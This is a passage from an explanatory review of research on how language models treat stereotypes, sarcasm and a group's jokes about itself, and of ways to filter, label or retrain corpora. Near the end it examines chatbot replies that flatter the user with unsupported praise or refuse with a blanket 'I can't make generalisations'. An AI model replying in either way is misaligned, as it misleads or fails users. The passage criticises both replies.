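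Judges who shared a language often disagreed if they lived in different countries. People in Portugal and Brazil judged the same 1,138 pairs. In Portugal, at least two of the three judges called 45% of them stereotypes, compared with 75% in Brazil. A question in Portuguese therefore doesn't show which community the user comes from. Similarly, a user who writes in Chinese could be from Henan, Taipei or Singapore.

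Bhutani and colleagues gave four models questions such as "I know a person who is 'orderly'" and asked the models to choose among four nationalities or regional groups. Only one choice matched a stereotype, and the models could also answer that they were unsure. The table shows how often the models chose the stereotyped group.

| Model | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 61.3% | 58.9% |
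| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.0% | 15.3% |

Three of the four models chose the stereotype more often in the local language, which gives some support to the idea that asking in a language brings out the stereotypes its speakers know. Part of the difference could come from the names, because some regional groups have no common English name and a model may not recognize a translation. The questions included flattering stereotypes and stereotypes about foreigners, so the table can't show whether asking in Italian made a model harsher about Italians. All four models date from early 2024 or before.

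*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviewed studies of stereotypes in different languages and found no single pattern in how language affects them.

### Knowing whose stereotype it is

A model that could tell who holds a stereotype might avoid some of these mistakes. It could say that a claim is a foreign prejudice about Chinese people, or a joke that people from Henan tell about themselves, instead of presenting it as fact. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues tested a simpler version of this ability in *Cultural (In)Competence* (October 2026). They gave four chat models 728 statements from SHADES and asked whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognize each as a stereotype. According to SHADES, for example, Americans would recognize the claim that Mexicans are lazy as a stereotype, but people in the Netherlands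 and China would not.

All four models answered yes far too often. When the researchers asked in English about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that Americans would not recognize. Mistral did best, rejecting 20.5%. The models seemed to treat almost any sweeping statement about a group as a stereotype that people everywhere know. If so, they are poorly equipped to distinguish what Chinese people say about themselves from what foreigners say about them.

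Asking in the local language sometimes helped. With Chinese instructions, Mistral's $F_1$ score for China rose from 0.428 to 0.497. ($F_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.) But Qwen did best on China with English instructions, and all the open models judged American stereotypes better in Dutch than in English. So the benefit can't come only from matching the language to the culture.

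To find out why, the researchers read 320 of the models' explanations for American statements that the models had judged correctly in Dutch but wrongly in English. The English explanations were often generic, while the Dutch ones used the American context more. This pattern appeared in 51 of 101 cases for Mistral, 31 of 41 for GPT-5.2, and only 8 of 90 for Llama.

The effect of post-training also depended on the language. In English, the base versions of Mistral and Llama recognized American stereotypes better than the chat versions (0.374 against 0.303 for Mistral, and 0.406 against 0.272 for Llama). For Dutch and Chinese stereotypes, the chat versions did better. The researchers suspect that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models give cautious, generic answers about stereotypes. They didn't test this directly, and the chat models differ from the base models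 in many other ways. If they are right, a model asked in Chinese could make better use of its knowledge of local jokes but be less cautious about repeating them.

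## Telling irony from assertion in text

Models that take almost any sweeping statement for a well-known stereotype will not reliably notice when one is a joke. A separate irony detector might help, and researchers have built many. Most judge a sentence by itself. That can work for "I love being stuck in traffic", but "We Henan people can't be trusted" may contain no clue that it is ironic. A detector can also use the surrounding thread, the author's other writing, or the site where the post appeared.

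Most of the research is on sarcasm, roughly irony that mocks someone or something, though many researchers use "sarcasm" and "irony" interchangeably. Studies usually report a detector's recall, the share of ironic posts it catches, and its precision, the share of posts it flags that are ironic. The $F_1$ score combines the two measures.

### Who decides that a post is ironic

Researchers need labelled posts to train or test a detector. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used six English datasets whose labels came from different people.

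The easiest method relies on hashtags. One of the six datasets, known as Ghosh, treats tweets as sarcastic if the writer added a tag such as #sarcasm or #irony. When Zhang and colleagues checked its 51,189 tweets, they threw out 7,804, about 15%, as noise. Hashtags also favour irony that the writer expects some readers to miss. Someone joking about manhole covers on a forum for Henan people doesn't expect that, so they have no reason to add a tag.

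Other researchers ask outside annotators whether a post is sarcastic. The Riloff dataset started with 1,600 tweets that had a sarcasm hashtag and 1,600 that didn't, and annotators labeled them with the hashtags removed. This method catches sarcasm that nobody tagged, but it records how a post reads to a stranger, so annotators will probably label a deadpan joke as sincere.

For iSarcasmEval, writers supplied their own texts, labelled them for sarcasm, and rewrote each sarcastic one to express the same message without sarcasm. Writers' own accounts are the best evidence of what they meant, but someone who half means a joke about their own province may not know how seriously they meant it.

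Hashtags, annotators and authors can label the same text differently without anyone having made a mistake. A deadpan joke may have no hashtag and sound sincere to an annotator, yet be ironic to its author. The author's label shows whether a model that repeats the joke as fact has changed its meaning, while the annotator's label is a better guide to whether anyone could have noticed the irony from the text.

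Labels also depend on the instructions given to annotators. In a 2022 competition on irony and stereotypes, annotators had to mark tweets whose writers meant the opposite of what they wrote. An annotator who strictly followed this traditional view of irony would mark "We are hopeless" as sincere.

### The sentence alone

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang and colleagues concluded that prompted large language models still trailed smaller classifiers at detecting sarcasm. They trained the classifiers on labelled examples from each of six datasets, but only prompted the 11 language models to answer "sarcastic" or "non-sarcastic". GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model, averaged an $F_1$ of 67.5 out of 100 when its prompt included two worked examples. RoBERTa, one of the classifiers, averaged about 72.5.

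The gap between the two kinds of model may be less reliable than it looks. GPT-4's scores on iSarcasmEval are consistent with a test of 299 texts, 38 of them sarcastic, in which it caught 34 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 58 of the others. On the same texts, RoBERTa's published precision of 66.4% and recall of 57.5% would imply an accuracy of about 91%, but the paper gives 78.9%. The researchers may have calculated scores differently for the two kinds of model. A useless detector can also get a high $F_1$ score. On a dataset of online debates where most of the test texts were sarcastic, Llama 2 called nearly everything sarcastic and scored 73.9, ahead of RoBERTa's 69.9.

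*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) includes a leaderboard with a separate test of hard sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of it, Qwen3 235B caught 99.8% and GPT-5 Mini 99.0%. These three models also did very well on the main set of posts, so they did not get their scores by calling everything sarcastic. All three date from 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models are probably at least as good on such posts.

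Some cheap models did far worse. GPT-4o-mini caught about a quarter of the hard sarcasm, and GPT-5 Nano caught 4.6%. This matters because a developer who has to label a whole corpus will want a cheap model. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also caught all the hard sarcasm, at a cost of $1.18 for 50,000 posts. At that rate, labelling the 1.8 billion texts in ChineseWebText 2.0 would cost about $42,000. The actual cost would be higher because most of those texts are longer than a social media post, but a large company could still afford it.

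Good results on one set of posts may not carry over to other languages or communities. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi 4 and Gemma 3 on single sentences of Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and found that a small model trained for the task did better. According to *RAM-SD* (2026), large language models perform best at detecting sarcasm but are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and can miss cultural nuances, which jokes about Henan depend on. No known result shows how the 2026 models perform on Chinese in-group irony, so the scores near 100% are best read as what is possible when the clues are in the text.

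### Promoting a stereotype or mentioning it

A program could also check for something simpler than irony, which is whether a sentence promotes a generalisation about a group or only mentions one. *GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) labels sentences this way. "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalisation, while "People think the French are very rude" only mentions one. "My French friends think I am rude" does neither, although it also contains "French" and "rude".

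The researchers took pairs of a group and an attribute from SeeGULL Multilingual, the collection of locally recognized stereotypes, and searched the web corpus mC4 for sentences containing both. Three annotators then judged each sentence. The finished dataset has over 50,000 sentences in nine languages, but none in Chinese.

On average across languages, only 5.9% of the sentences made or mentioned a generalisation, ranging from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali. A filter that deleted every sentence containing "Irish" and "hard-drinking", or another such pair, would therefore remove mostly harmless text. Of the English sentences that made or mentioned a generalisation, 79% promoted it, while slightly more than half of the Arabic ones only mentioned it.

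Davani and colleagues trained classifiers to find the generalisations and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across every possible cut-off for flagging a sentence. A perfect classifier would score 100, and random guessing about 6. The best classifier scored 57.9 overall in the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 58.7), with 67.3 in English but only 17.8 in Bengali. The same model trained on English alone scored 46.4 overall. A Chinese version would probably need its own labelled sentences.

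GeniL's distinction resembles the one between using and mentioning an expression, but it doesn't separate irony from assertion, because nothing in the text marks an ironic mention as a mention. An annotator who sees only "Henan people can't be trusted" should label it as promoting a generalisation. That label describes the sentence correctly, even if the writer was mocking a landlord.

The labels fit a chatbot's answers better, because those answers are usually not ironic. "There is an old joke that people from Henan steal manhole covers" mentions a stereotype, whereas "Henan people tend to be dishonest" promotes it. A checker could let the first answer through and stop the second. It would still miss claims that build up over several sentences, as in Davani and colleagues' example of someone who describes meeting a French man at a station and then adds, "Of course, he was rude!"

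### The thread

The surrounding conversation should help, as it did for the annotators of sexist comments on Weibo. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave models lines of dialogue with the preceding conversation and had them label each line as one of seven types of sarcasm or as not sarcastic. One type was self-deprecating sarcasm, as in "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!"

After four annotators had agreed on the correct labels, a fifth labelled everything independently and recognized 87% of the self-deprecating lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognized 26% when it reasoned step by step and 35% when prompted to compare the emotion of the line with the emotion of the situation. These percentages match 20, 6 and 8 lines out of 23. With so few lines, the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the person and the model is large.

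Part of the gap comes from having to name the type of sarcasm. Models that were unsure often chose "deadpan", so Claude may have noticed that some of the lines were sarcastic without seeing whom they mocked. Noticing the sarcasm would be enough to keep a model from treating a group's joke about itself as a claim.

The prompt about emotions helped Claude find more self-mockery, but the share of sincere lines it recognized as sincere fell from 91% to 66%. Context didn't always prevent mistakes. In one conversation, one friend catches another in a lie and teases him about walking down "Liars' Lane". All the models labelled the teasing as obnoxious sarcasm, although the annotators thought it wasn't sarcastic at all. A model that can't recognize friendly rudeness between two people may also misjudge it among people from the same province.

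Gao and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the earlier dialogue, so the test doesn't measure how much that dialogue helps. The jokes are about individuals rather than groups.

### The author's history

If someone has spent years defending Henan people online, "We Henan people can't be trusted" is probably a joke. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that, in Chinese sarcasm, the same words can mean different things from different users. It describes Chinese sarcasm datasets as scarce and costly to build. Most contain the post and its immediate context but nothing the user wrote before. A crawler that saves pages one at a time also separates a post from the user's earlier ones.

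Researchers have collected English-language authors' past posts on a modest scale. *Profiling Irony and Stereotype Spreaders on Twitter (IROSTEREO)* (Ortega-Bueno, Chulvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition whose annotators looked for tweets that meant the opposite of what they said. The dataset contains 200 tweets from each of 600 Twitter users. The organizers searched for users who mentioned social groups, with and without a hashtag such as #irony. They counted a user as ironic if annotators found more than five ironic tweets, and half of the users met that threshold.

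More than 60 teams tried to tell the ironic users from the others, and the best team classified 179 of the 180 test users correctly. But the way the organizers collected the data made the task easier. When they trained a simple classifier on 200 words that were much more common in one class than in the other, it was right 88% of the time. The words typical of ironic users included emoticons and the names of politicians, so a program could do well by learning what these users talked about, without detecting irony.

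The teams' programs also wrongly called 15.45% of non-ironic users ironic and missed 9.18% of the ironic ones. Calling somebody a spreader of stereotypes is a serious accusation, and Ortega-Bueno and colleagues warn that such errors could have ethical or legal consequences.

In a smaller task that is closer to what we need, the organizers asked whether each of the 200 ironic users who employed stereotypes did so for or against the groups concerned. One user agreed that every state should have its own wall, since those "pesky immigrants" might show up anywhere. The annotators judged this to be in the immigrants' favour, because the user was echoing a prejudice to ridicule it. They classified 58 users as mostly supportive and 142 as mostly hostile.

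None of the seven teams beat the organizers' baseline, a statistical method that compares how often each class uses each word. The baseline's macro $F_1$, the average of the $F_1$ scores for the two classes, was 0.76, and the best team's was 0.62. Two entries labelled every user as hostile and were right 80% of the time. The test included only 12 supportive users, so a larger one might have had a different winner. Still, recognizing an ironic person was much easier than recognizing whether their irony was hostile or supportive. The dataset doesn't record whether users belonged to the groups they joked about.

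### Guessing whether the author belongs

Group membership strongly affected how members judged slurs in the community study described earlier. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether programs could use such information. The dataset contained 4,983 social media posts with terms for LGBTQ+ people, many of them slurs. Five annotators per post decided whether its author used the term in a reclaimed way. Nineteen teams built programs to predict the majority's answer, first from the text alone and then, in Italian and Spanish, also from the author's profile biography.

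| Language | Reclaimed | Annotators' agreement | Best score, text only | Best score, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.30 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.16 | 0.642 | no biographies |

The scores are macro $F_1$, and agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. Programs scored highest in the language where annotators agreed most. In English, the annotators agreed so little that it is unclear what a perfect score would mean. They labelled one post as reclaimed although its author claimed to use the word only when working on cars.

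The high Italian scores are partly due to spelling. Three altered spellings of one slur appeared 61 times in the Italian test posts, always in reclaimed uses, while 451 of 456 appearances of "trans" were in posts that weren't reclaimed. Programs could learn these patterns without working out anyone's intention, but self-mockery in ordinary words has no such patterns.

Biographies helped less than the organizers expected. The organizers could compare 24 entries, including their own baselines, with and without biographies, and 15 did worse with them. Teams blamed generic descriptions such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which added words but no useful information. The result shows that these biographies were a poor way to identify group membership, not that membership is irrelevant.

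Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to estimate membership explicitly. They first had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each tweet and biography and decide whether they suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or identified with it. It answered yes for about 40% of the authors. They then trained a smaller network, the user encoder, to predict these answers. A second network, the text encoder, learned to recognize reclaimed slurs. Both read the tweet and the biography, and the system combined their results:

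$$h = g \odot h_{\text{text}} + (1 - g) \odot h_{\text{user}}$$

Here $h_{\text{text}}$ and $h_{\text{user}}$ are the lists of numbers that the two encoders produce, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate $g$ has a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, which the system learns to set for each post. Higher values give more weight to the text encoder. A final classifier uses $h$ to decide whether the slur is reclaimed.

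The user encoder matched DeepSeek's answers for 75% of Italian authors and 79% of Spanish ones. Nobody checked with the authors, so the real error rate could be higher or lower. On Tedeschini and Fasulo's own development data, the full system scored slightly below a single network in both languages, though neither difference was significant. On the official test, it scored 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish, while the organizers' simpler baseline scored 0.898 and 0.697. The extra stage therefore seems not to have helped in Spanish and may have lowered the score in Italian.

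The design doesn't cleanly test the effect of membership. DeepSeek was given the tweet as well as the biography, so a friendly use of a slur could itself have led it to label the author as a member. Tedeschini and Fasulo also got better results when they let the user encoder change during the final training, but the encoder may then have stopped representing membership.

Knowing that an author belongs to a group isn't enough to tell how they meant a post. In the Italian training data, DeepSeek linked 430 authors to the community, but only 207 posts were reclaimed, so at least half of the posts from supposed members were something else, such as neutral descriptions or criticism from within the community.

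Guessing people's identities also creates risks for them. Tedeschini and Fasulo list privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and report no results for individual users. On their project page, they add that they don't endorse using the user encoder to expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. But a company that labelled a corpus this way would have to make such guesses about millions of people who never agreed to it. Even a list of users who are probably from Henan could harm them if it reached an employer or landlord who refuses Henan applicants.

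A detector that relied on group membership would probably also misread some members more often than others. Members who don't disclose their membership would look like outsiders, so the detector would be more likely to mistake their jokes for attacks than the jokes of members who do.

### Finding irony among 10,000 posts

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 10,000 posts, 500 (5%) of which are ironic. The detector catches 80% of the ironic posts and wrongly flags 10% of the sincere ones. It therefore flags 400 ironic posts, misses 100, and flags 950 of the 9,500 sincere posts, so only about 30% of the 1,350 flagged posts are ironic.

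In general, if $\pi$ is the share of ironic posts, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of sincere posts it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

A real detector could be as bad as the one in the example. In *SarcasmBench*, GPT-4 caught 89.5% of the sarcastic texts in iSarcasmEval and wrongly flagged about 22% of the non-sarcastic ones. Roughly one text in eight was sarcastic, so its precision was 37%. With the same error rates and only 5% sarcasm, its precision would fall to about 17%.

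Many test sets hide this problem because their makers include nearly equal numbers of ironic and sincere posts. If half of the 10,000 posts were ironic, our detector's precision would be 89%. If 2.71% were ironic, as in one of the Weibo datasets described earlier, its precision would be 18%.

In a corpus of 1.8 billion texts, 5% of them ironic, the detector would correctly flag 72 million texts and wrongly flag 171 million. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would remove more than two sincere texts for every ironic one and leave 18 million ironic texts in the corpus. Many of the sincere texts removed would probably be complaints and heated arguments, because they share irony's exaggeration and strong language.

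Jokes by a group about itself are much rarer than irony in general. A developer looking for them would therefore first select texts that make a claim about the group, so that jokes make up a larger share of what is left, and then run a detector. If such jokes made up one text in a million, a detector with these error rates, run on unfiltered text, would find 1,440 of them and wrongly flag about 180 million other texts.

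Knowing the source would help for the same reason. If a detector flagged a post about Henan as a joke, it would usually be right on a forum where half of such posts are jokes, and usually wrong on a newspaper's site. The detector could take the website into account without guessing about an individual author. But cleaned corpora often don't record the source, and people also post sincere complaints on joke forums.

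If 5% of posts were ironic and a better detector caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, 84% of the posts it flagged would be ironic. The best models on the 2026 leaderboard may come close to those error rates on the leaderboard's own posts. If they did as well on Chinese forums, the remaining difficulty would be the posts that even members of the group can't agree on.

### When a model's answer hides what it has recognized

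All the tests of language models so far have relied on the models' answers, but a model that answers badly may still distinguish irony from assertion internally. In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock compared the answers of six open base models and their post-trained versions with probes of their internal activity.

The main task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't. The models often ranked the texts in the wrong order, leaning more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. A developer couldn't correct this by changing the cut-off, as they could if the models just answered "human" too often.

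Post-training made the answers worse on average in this task. In another task, which asked whether statements were true, several base models answered poorly when the statements contained a negation, but the answers improved after post-training. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Post-training can therefore make a model better or worse at using a distinction it already represents.

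Laubrock didn't test irony. The closest task may be a smaller one about whether hotel reviews were genuine, since it also concerns whether writers mean what they write. Its results were less conclusive. The study therefore gives a reason to look inside models that miss sarcasm, but doesn't establish that they recognize it. GPT-5 Nano may or may not have represented some of the hard sarcasm it failed to report.

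Laubrock also told the models how common AI texts were, which should affect how readily they answer "AI". Base models adjusted their answers too little, and most post-trained ones adjusted too much. If the same happens with irony, adding "only 5% of these posts are ironic" to a chat model's prompt won't make it flag the right number.

Laubrock also trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages were reversed. A developer who trained a detector on labelled jokes from Weibo would need to test it separately on Tieba, because the training could make it worse there.

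## What developers can do with ironic text and with the answer

A developer who has run an irony detector over a training corpus can delete the posts it flags as probable jokes, label them, rewrite them, or leave them in and correct the model's answers afterwards. No known study has tried any of this on a group's jokes about itself, so the evidence comes from related problems such as toxic text, dialects and unreliable sources.

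### Deleting the text

The watch makers could remove the offending text after parents complained, but a developer has to delete training text before training starts. Detectors make many mistakes, so deleting the text they flag would also remove a lot of sincere text. Developers usually delete text that contains certain words or has a high toxicity score, and researchers have studied what else this removes.

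The best-known case is C4, an English corpus that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. They dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words that was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined 100,000 of the dropped pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Only 31% fell into groups largely about sex. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

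Dodge and colleagues also used a program trained on tweets to sort pages by the variety of English they most resembled. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to the English of Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those closest to the English of white Americans. Dodge and colleagues point out that the list includes the n-word, which people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. They advise against using such lists at all.

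The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same program to look for African American Language, their term for the variety, in 12 corpora. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts it picked from C4. Even among the texts the program scored as most likely to be in the variety, the speakers recognized its features in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of what the word list removed was probably spam.

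The general pattern still seems real. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. They also estimate that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. That estimate is rough, because the three speakers who judged the texts agreed no better than chance on which ones were stereotyped. Some texts in the corpora only sounded like African American Language and came from companies' social media accounts. A filter for jokes about Henan could likewise delete the forum where people from Henan talk to each other and keep outsiders' versions of the jokes.

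In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted mentions of people instead of text written by them. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. They conclude that filters affect women most, but this holds only for the word lists and toxicity classifiers. The two quality filters removed far more text, and more of it was about men. One of them cut 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Quality filters may therefore matter more than toxicity filters for forum jokes, which don't look much like Wikipedia articles.

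In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. In 16 cases, they wanted to keep a sentence because it was first-person testimony. But the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which their automatic systems disagreed, so the filters are probably right more often on ordinary text.

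Deletion also removes examples a model could learn from. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which models trained on text without toxic content became worse at recognizing toxicity. Similarly, a model that has never seen the manhole joke is unlikely to repeat it but also can't explain it to someone from Henan who has heard it at work.

All these studies used English text. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on commercial models, because developers disclose little. Among the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention filtering out harmful text.

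### Labelling where the text came from

A developer can keep the jokes and put a label before each document to show where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears on the web both in biographies and in memes saying that Tim doesn't cook anymore. In ordinary pretraining, only the text itself shows which is which.

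For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $m$ is the label and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the original formula for pretraining. The model doesn't have to predict the label, only to use it. The last 10% of training has no labels, because users don't type a website's name before their questions. Without this last stage, the model did much worse on unlabelled questions. On one science test, its score was 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

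A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in both stages matched the average test results of an ordinary one while using a third less training text. The labels also let the researchers steer the model. When they put Wikipedia's address at the start of the prompt, the model's output was several times less likely to be toxic than an ordinary model's without the address. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

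This could work for jokes in two ways. During training, a label naming the joking forum would make "we Henan people can't be trusted" easier to predict, so the model would be less likely to learn it as a general claim about Henan. After training, a developer could put the name of a reference site before a user's question, which should reduce the weight of joking threads in the mixture formula. But Gao and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability, so their results don't show whether labels would stop a model from politely repeating a stereotype.

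At least one developer already trains a large model this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model, describes labels giving each text's content type, language, domain and source. The amount of detail probably matters, because in *Beyond URLs* (2025) detailed labels made pretraining faster but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. If the same is true of irony, a label like "web page, Chinese" would be too vague, and it would have to name the forum.

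#### Short questions

Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with an artificial language. Five layers of rules generated each string, and every layer had two versions. Half the training strings had labels showing which versions had produced them, and the other half had blanks instead.

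The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Tokens given | Trained without labels | Labels for three layers | Labels for all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

After five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. They had relied on the labels during training and couldn't identify the rules from so little text. With longer beginnings, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or slightly better.

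"Are Chinese people honest?" is also a short prompt with few signs of where it comes from, so a model trained with labels might be worse at recognizing that a sincere question should be answered from a sincere source. The artificial language exaggerates this risk, because its symbols carry far less information than real words and a chat model usually receives instructions before the user's question. Developers should still test labelled models on one-line questions as well as long ones.

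#### Learning which sources to trust

A label could also help a model learn how much to trust a source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave 4,000 famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and finetuned a model on definitions of these names and on questions and answers about the people.

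Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. If a definition with the first tag said "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, for example, the answers about "xyz" described a queen. In the next stage, the model read new definitions with the same tags but no answers. It later answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from definitions with that tag, although nobody had told it which tag was reliable.

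The effect was small. In a more direct test of whether the model had learned whom a name stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained. When the researchers made the tags right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on a definition's tag than on whether that definition had matched the answers. Such a model might also treat a joke as fact because a normally reliable newspaper had quoted it.

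The method depends on a way to tell which source is right. In the experiment, the answers showed this, but no answer key exists for the character of people from Henan. The rest of the corpus would have to serve as one, and if many other pages repeat the stereotype, the joking forum will look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this danger for conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings. Their experiment is more encouraging than the one in which models learned false claims from documents labelled as false, but it used toy data and checkable claims.

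### Rewriting jokes, or answering them

A developer could have a language model rewrite a joke instead of deleting or labelling it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues designed a procedure for old books and newspapers, which are too scarce to throw away (*Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024). A classifier scores each text from 0 to 3 in five categories: racism and bias about origin, sexism and homophobia, religious bias, bias about disability, and violence. If the scores add up to 7 or more, a language model rewrites the text to remove the toxic content. Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, get a content warning. The rest stay as they are.

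By these rules, "Henan people can't be trusted" would probably score 2 for bias about origin, since it expresses a prejudice without much aggression, and would stay unchanged. A 3 would only add a warning. A total of 7 requires points in at least three categories, so the procedure would never rewrite a joke that scored only for origin. A warning may not help much, since the disclaimers on false documents did little when the claims were plausible.

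Rewriting can misrepresent ironic text. If a text contains only a toxic belief, the language model turns it into a statement against that belief. It might turn the manhole joke into "People from Henan are trustworthy," which the author didn't say either. A faithful version would say that a user from Henan mocked a landlord by pretending to be a thief. To write that, the model would need to see the thread and understand the joke.

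The procedure takes a manageable amount of computing time if a small classifier first picks out the texts that need attention. Arnett and colleagues report that their classifier scored 100,000 texts in 5 minutes on one graphics chip, while a large model took 205 minutes. At those speeds, scoring 1.8 billion texts of similar length, the number in ChineseWebText 2.0, would take one chip about two months with the classifier and seven years with the large model. Arnett and colleagues don't report training a model on the rewritten text, so its effect on a model's answers is unknown.

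Developers can also train models on jokes paired with serious answers. The best-known source of such jokes is Ruozhiba, a Tieba forum for absurd questions. One user reasons that if 70% of the human body is water, seven people in ten must be water in disguise. An earlier team reported that models finetuned on Ruozhiba questions and GPT-written answers did better than models finetuned on other sources.

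Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly*, looked for the reason. They had GPT-4 write eight rules describing what made the questions distinctive, such as "counterintuitive thinking". GPT-4 then rewrote about 13,000 ordinary exam questions according to each rule, keeping the correct answers. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on each rewritten set and tested it on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

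The best set improved the overall score by about half a percentage point. But training on the original exam questions gave almost the same result, with 66.27% correct compared with 66.28% for the best silly version. Effects on single subjects were larger. One rule raised the score on global facts by about 5%, and another lowered the score on econometrics by 6.14%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the earlier team's success may partly reflect its grading method, because a GPT model graded the answers and may have given higher scores to text by another GPT model.

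The study gives developers little reason to expect that silly questions will make a model cleverer. It measured general ability, not bias, and it trained models on exam questions rewritten in the forum's style rather than on the forum's own jokes. Nobody seems to have tested whether pairing a group's jokes with serious answers would stop a model from repeating them as fact. The experiment in which models learned to pretend offers some hope, because a clear instruction kept false claims from spreading to other answers. Similarly, one training example could ask for a joke in the voice of a forum user, and a second could ask whether the joke is true.

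### Training on questions from members

Developers can also leave the corpus unchanged and train the chat model how to answer. They would collect sincere questions that people ask about their own groups, in the words and languages those people use. Members of each group would then write good answers or rate several of the model's answers.

The collection should include several versions of each question, such as one from a member of the group, one from an outsider and one from somebody who doesn't say. Some should be half joking, and some should contain true criticism, because if every unflattering premise in the examples were false, the model could learn to deny all criticism. It could also learn to laugh at people in despair if every "we" introduced a joke.

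Post-training can change what a model says about a group, as the shift in Qwen's view of China suggests. It is less clear whether it would produce good answers to member questions. Chat models already trained heavily in politeness still gave autistic users stereotyped advice in a kind tone. Raters who look only for rudeness will approve such answers. Members are more likely to notice the stereotype, but some may prefer flattery, and they will disagree about which answers are acceptable, as the native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study did.

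No company can find raters for every province, profession and hobby, so the training has to carry over to groups it didn't include. A developer could check this by leaving some groups out of the training and then testing the model on them. If the model handles the manhole joke well after training but still tells people from Lucania that they are all in the mafia, the training hasn't carried over.

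### Four replies to "Why are we so dishonest?"

Suppose a user mentions being from Henan and asks a chatbot, "Why are we so dishonest?" The model might answer that centuries of poverty and famine taught people there to cheat to survive. This sounds sympathetic, but it treats the joke as fact and invents a cause for it. A user who had doubts about their own people now has what looks like expert confirmation.

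The model might instead reply that people from Henan are among the most honest in China. That is kinder, but the model has no more evidence for it. A user who was half joking will recognize the flattery, and one whose cousin just cheated them out of their savings will feel ignored.

A model that refuses, for example by saying "I can't make generalisations about groups of people", avoids both false claims. But the user doesn't learn that the premise is doubtful, and some users will conclude that the truth is too unpleasant to say. Refusing also implies that the user, who may be hurt, has asked for something improper.

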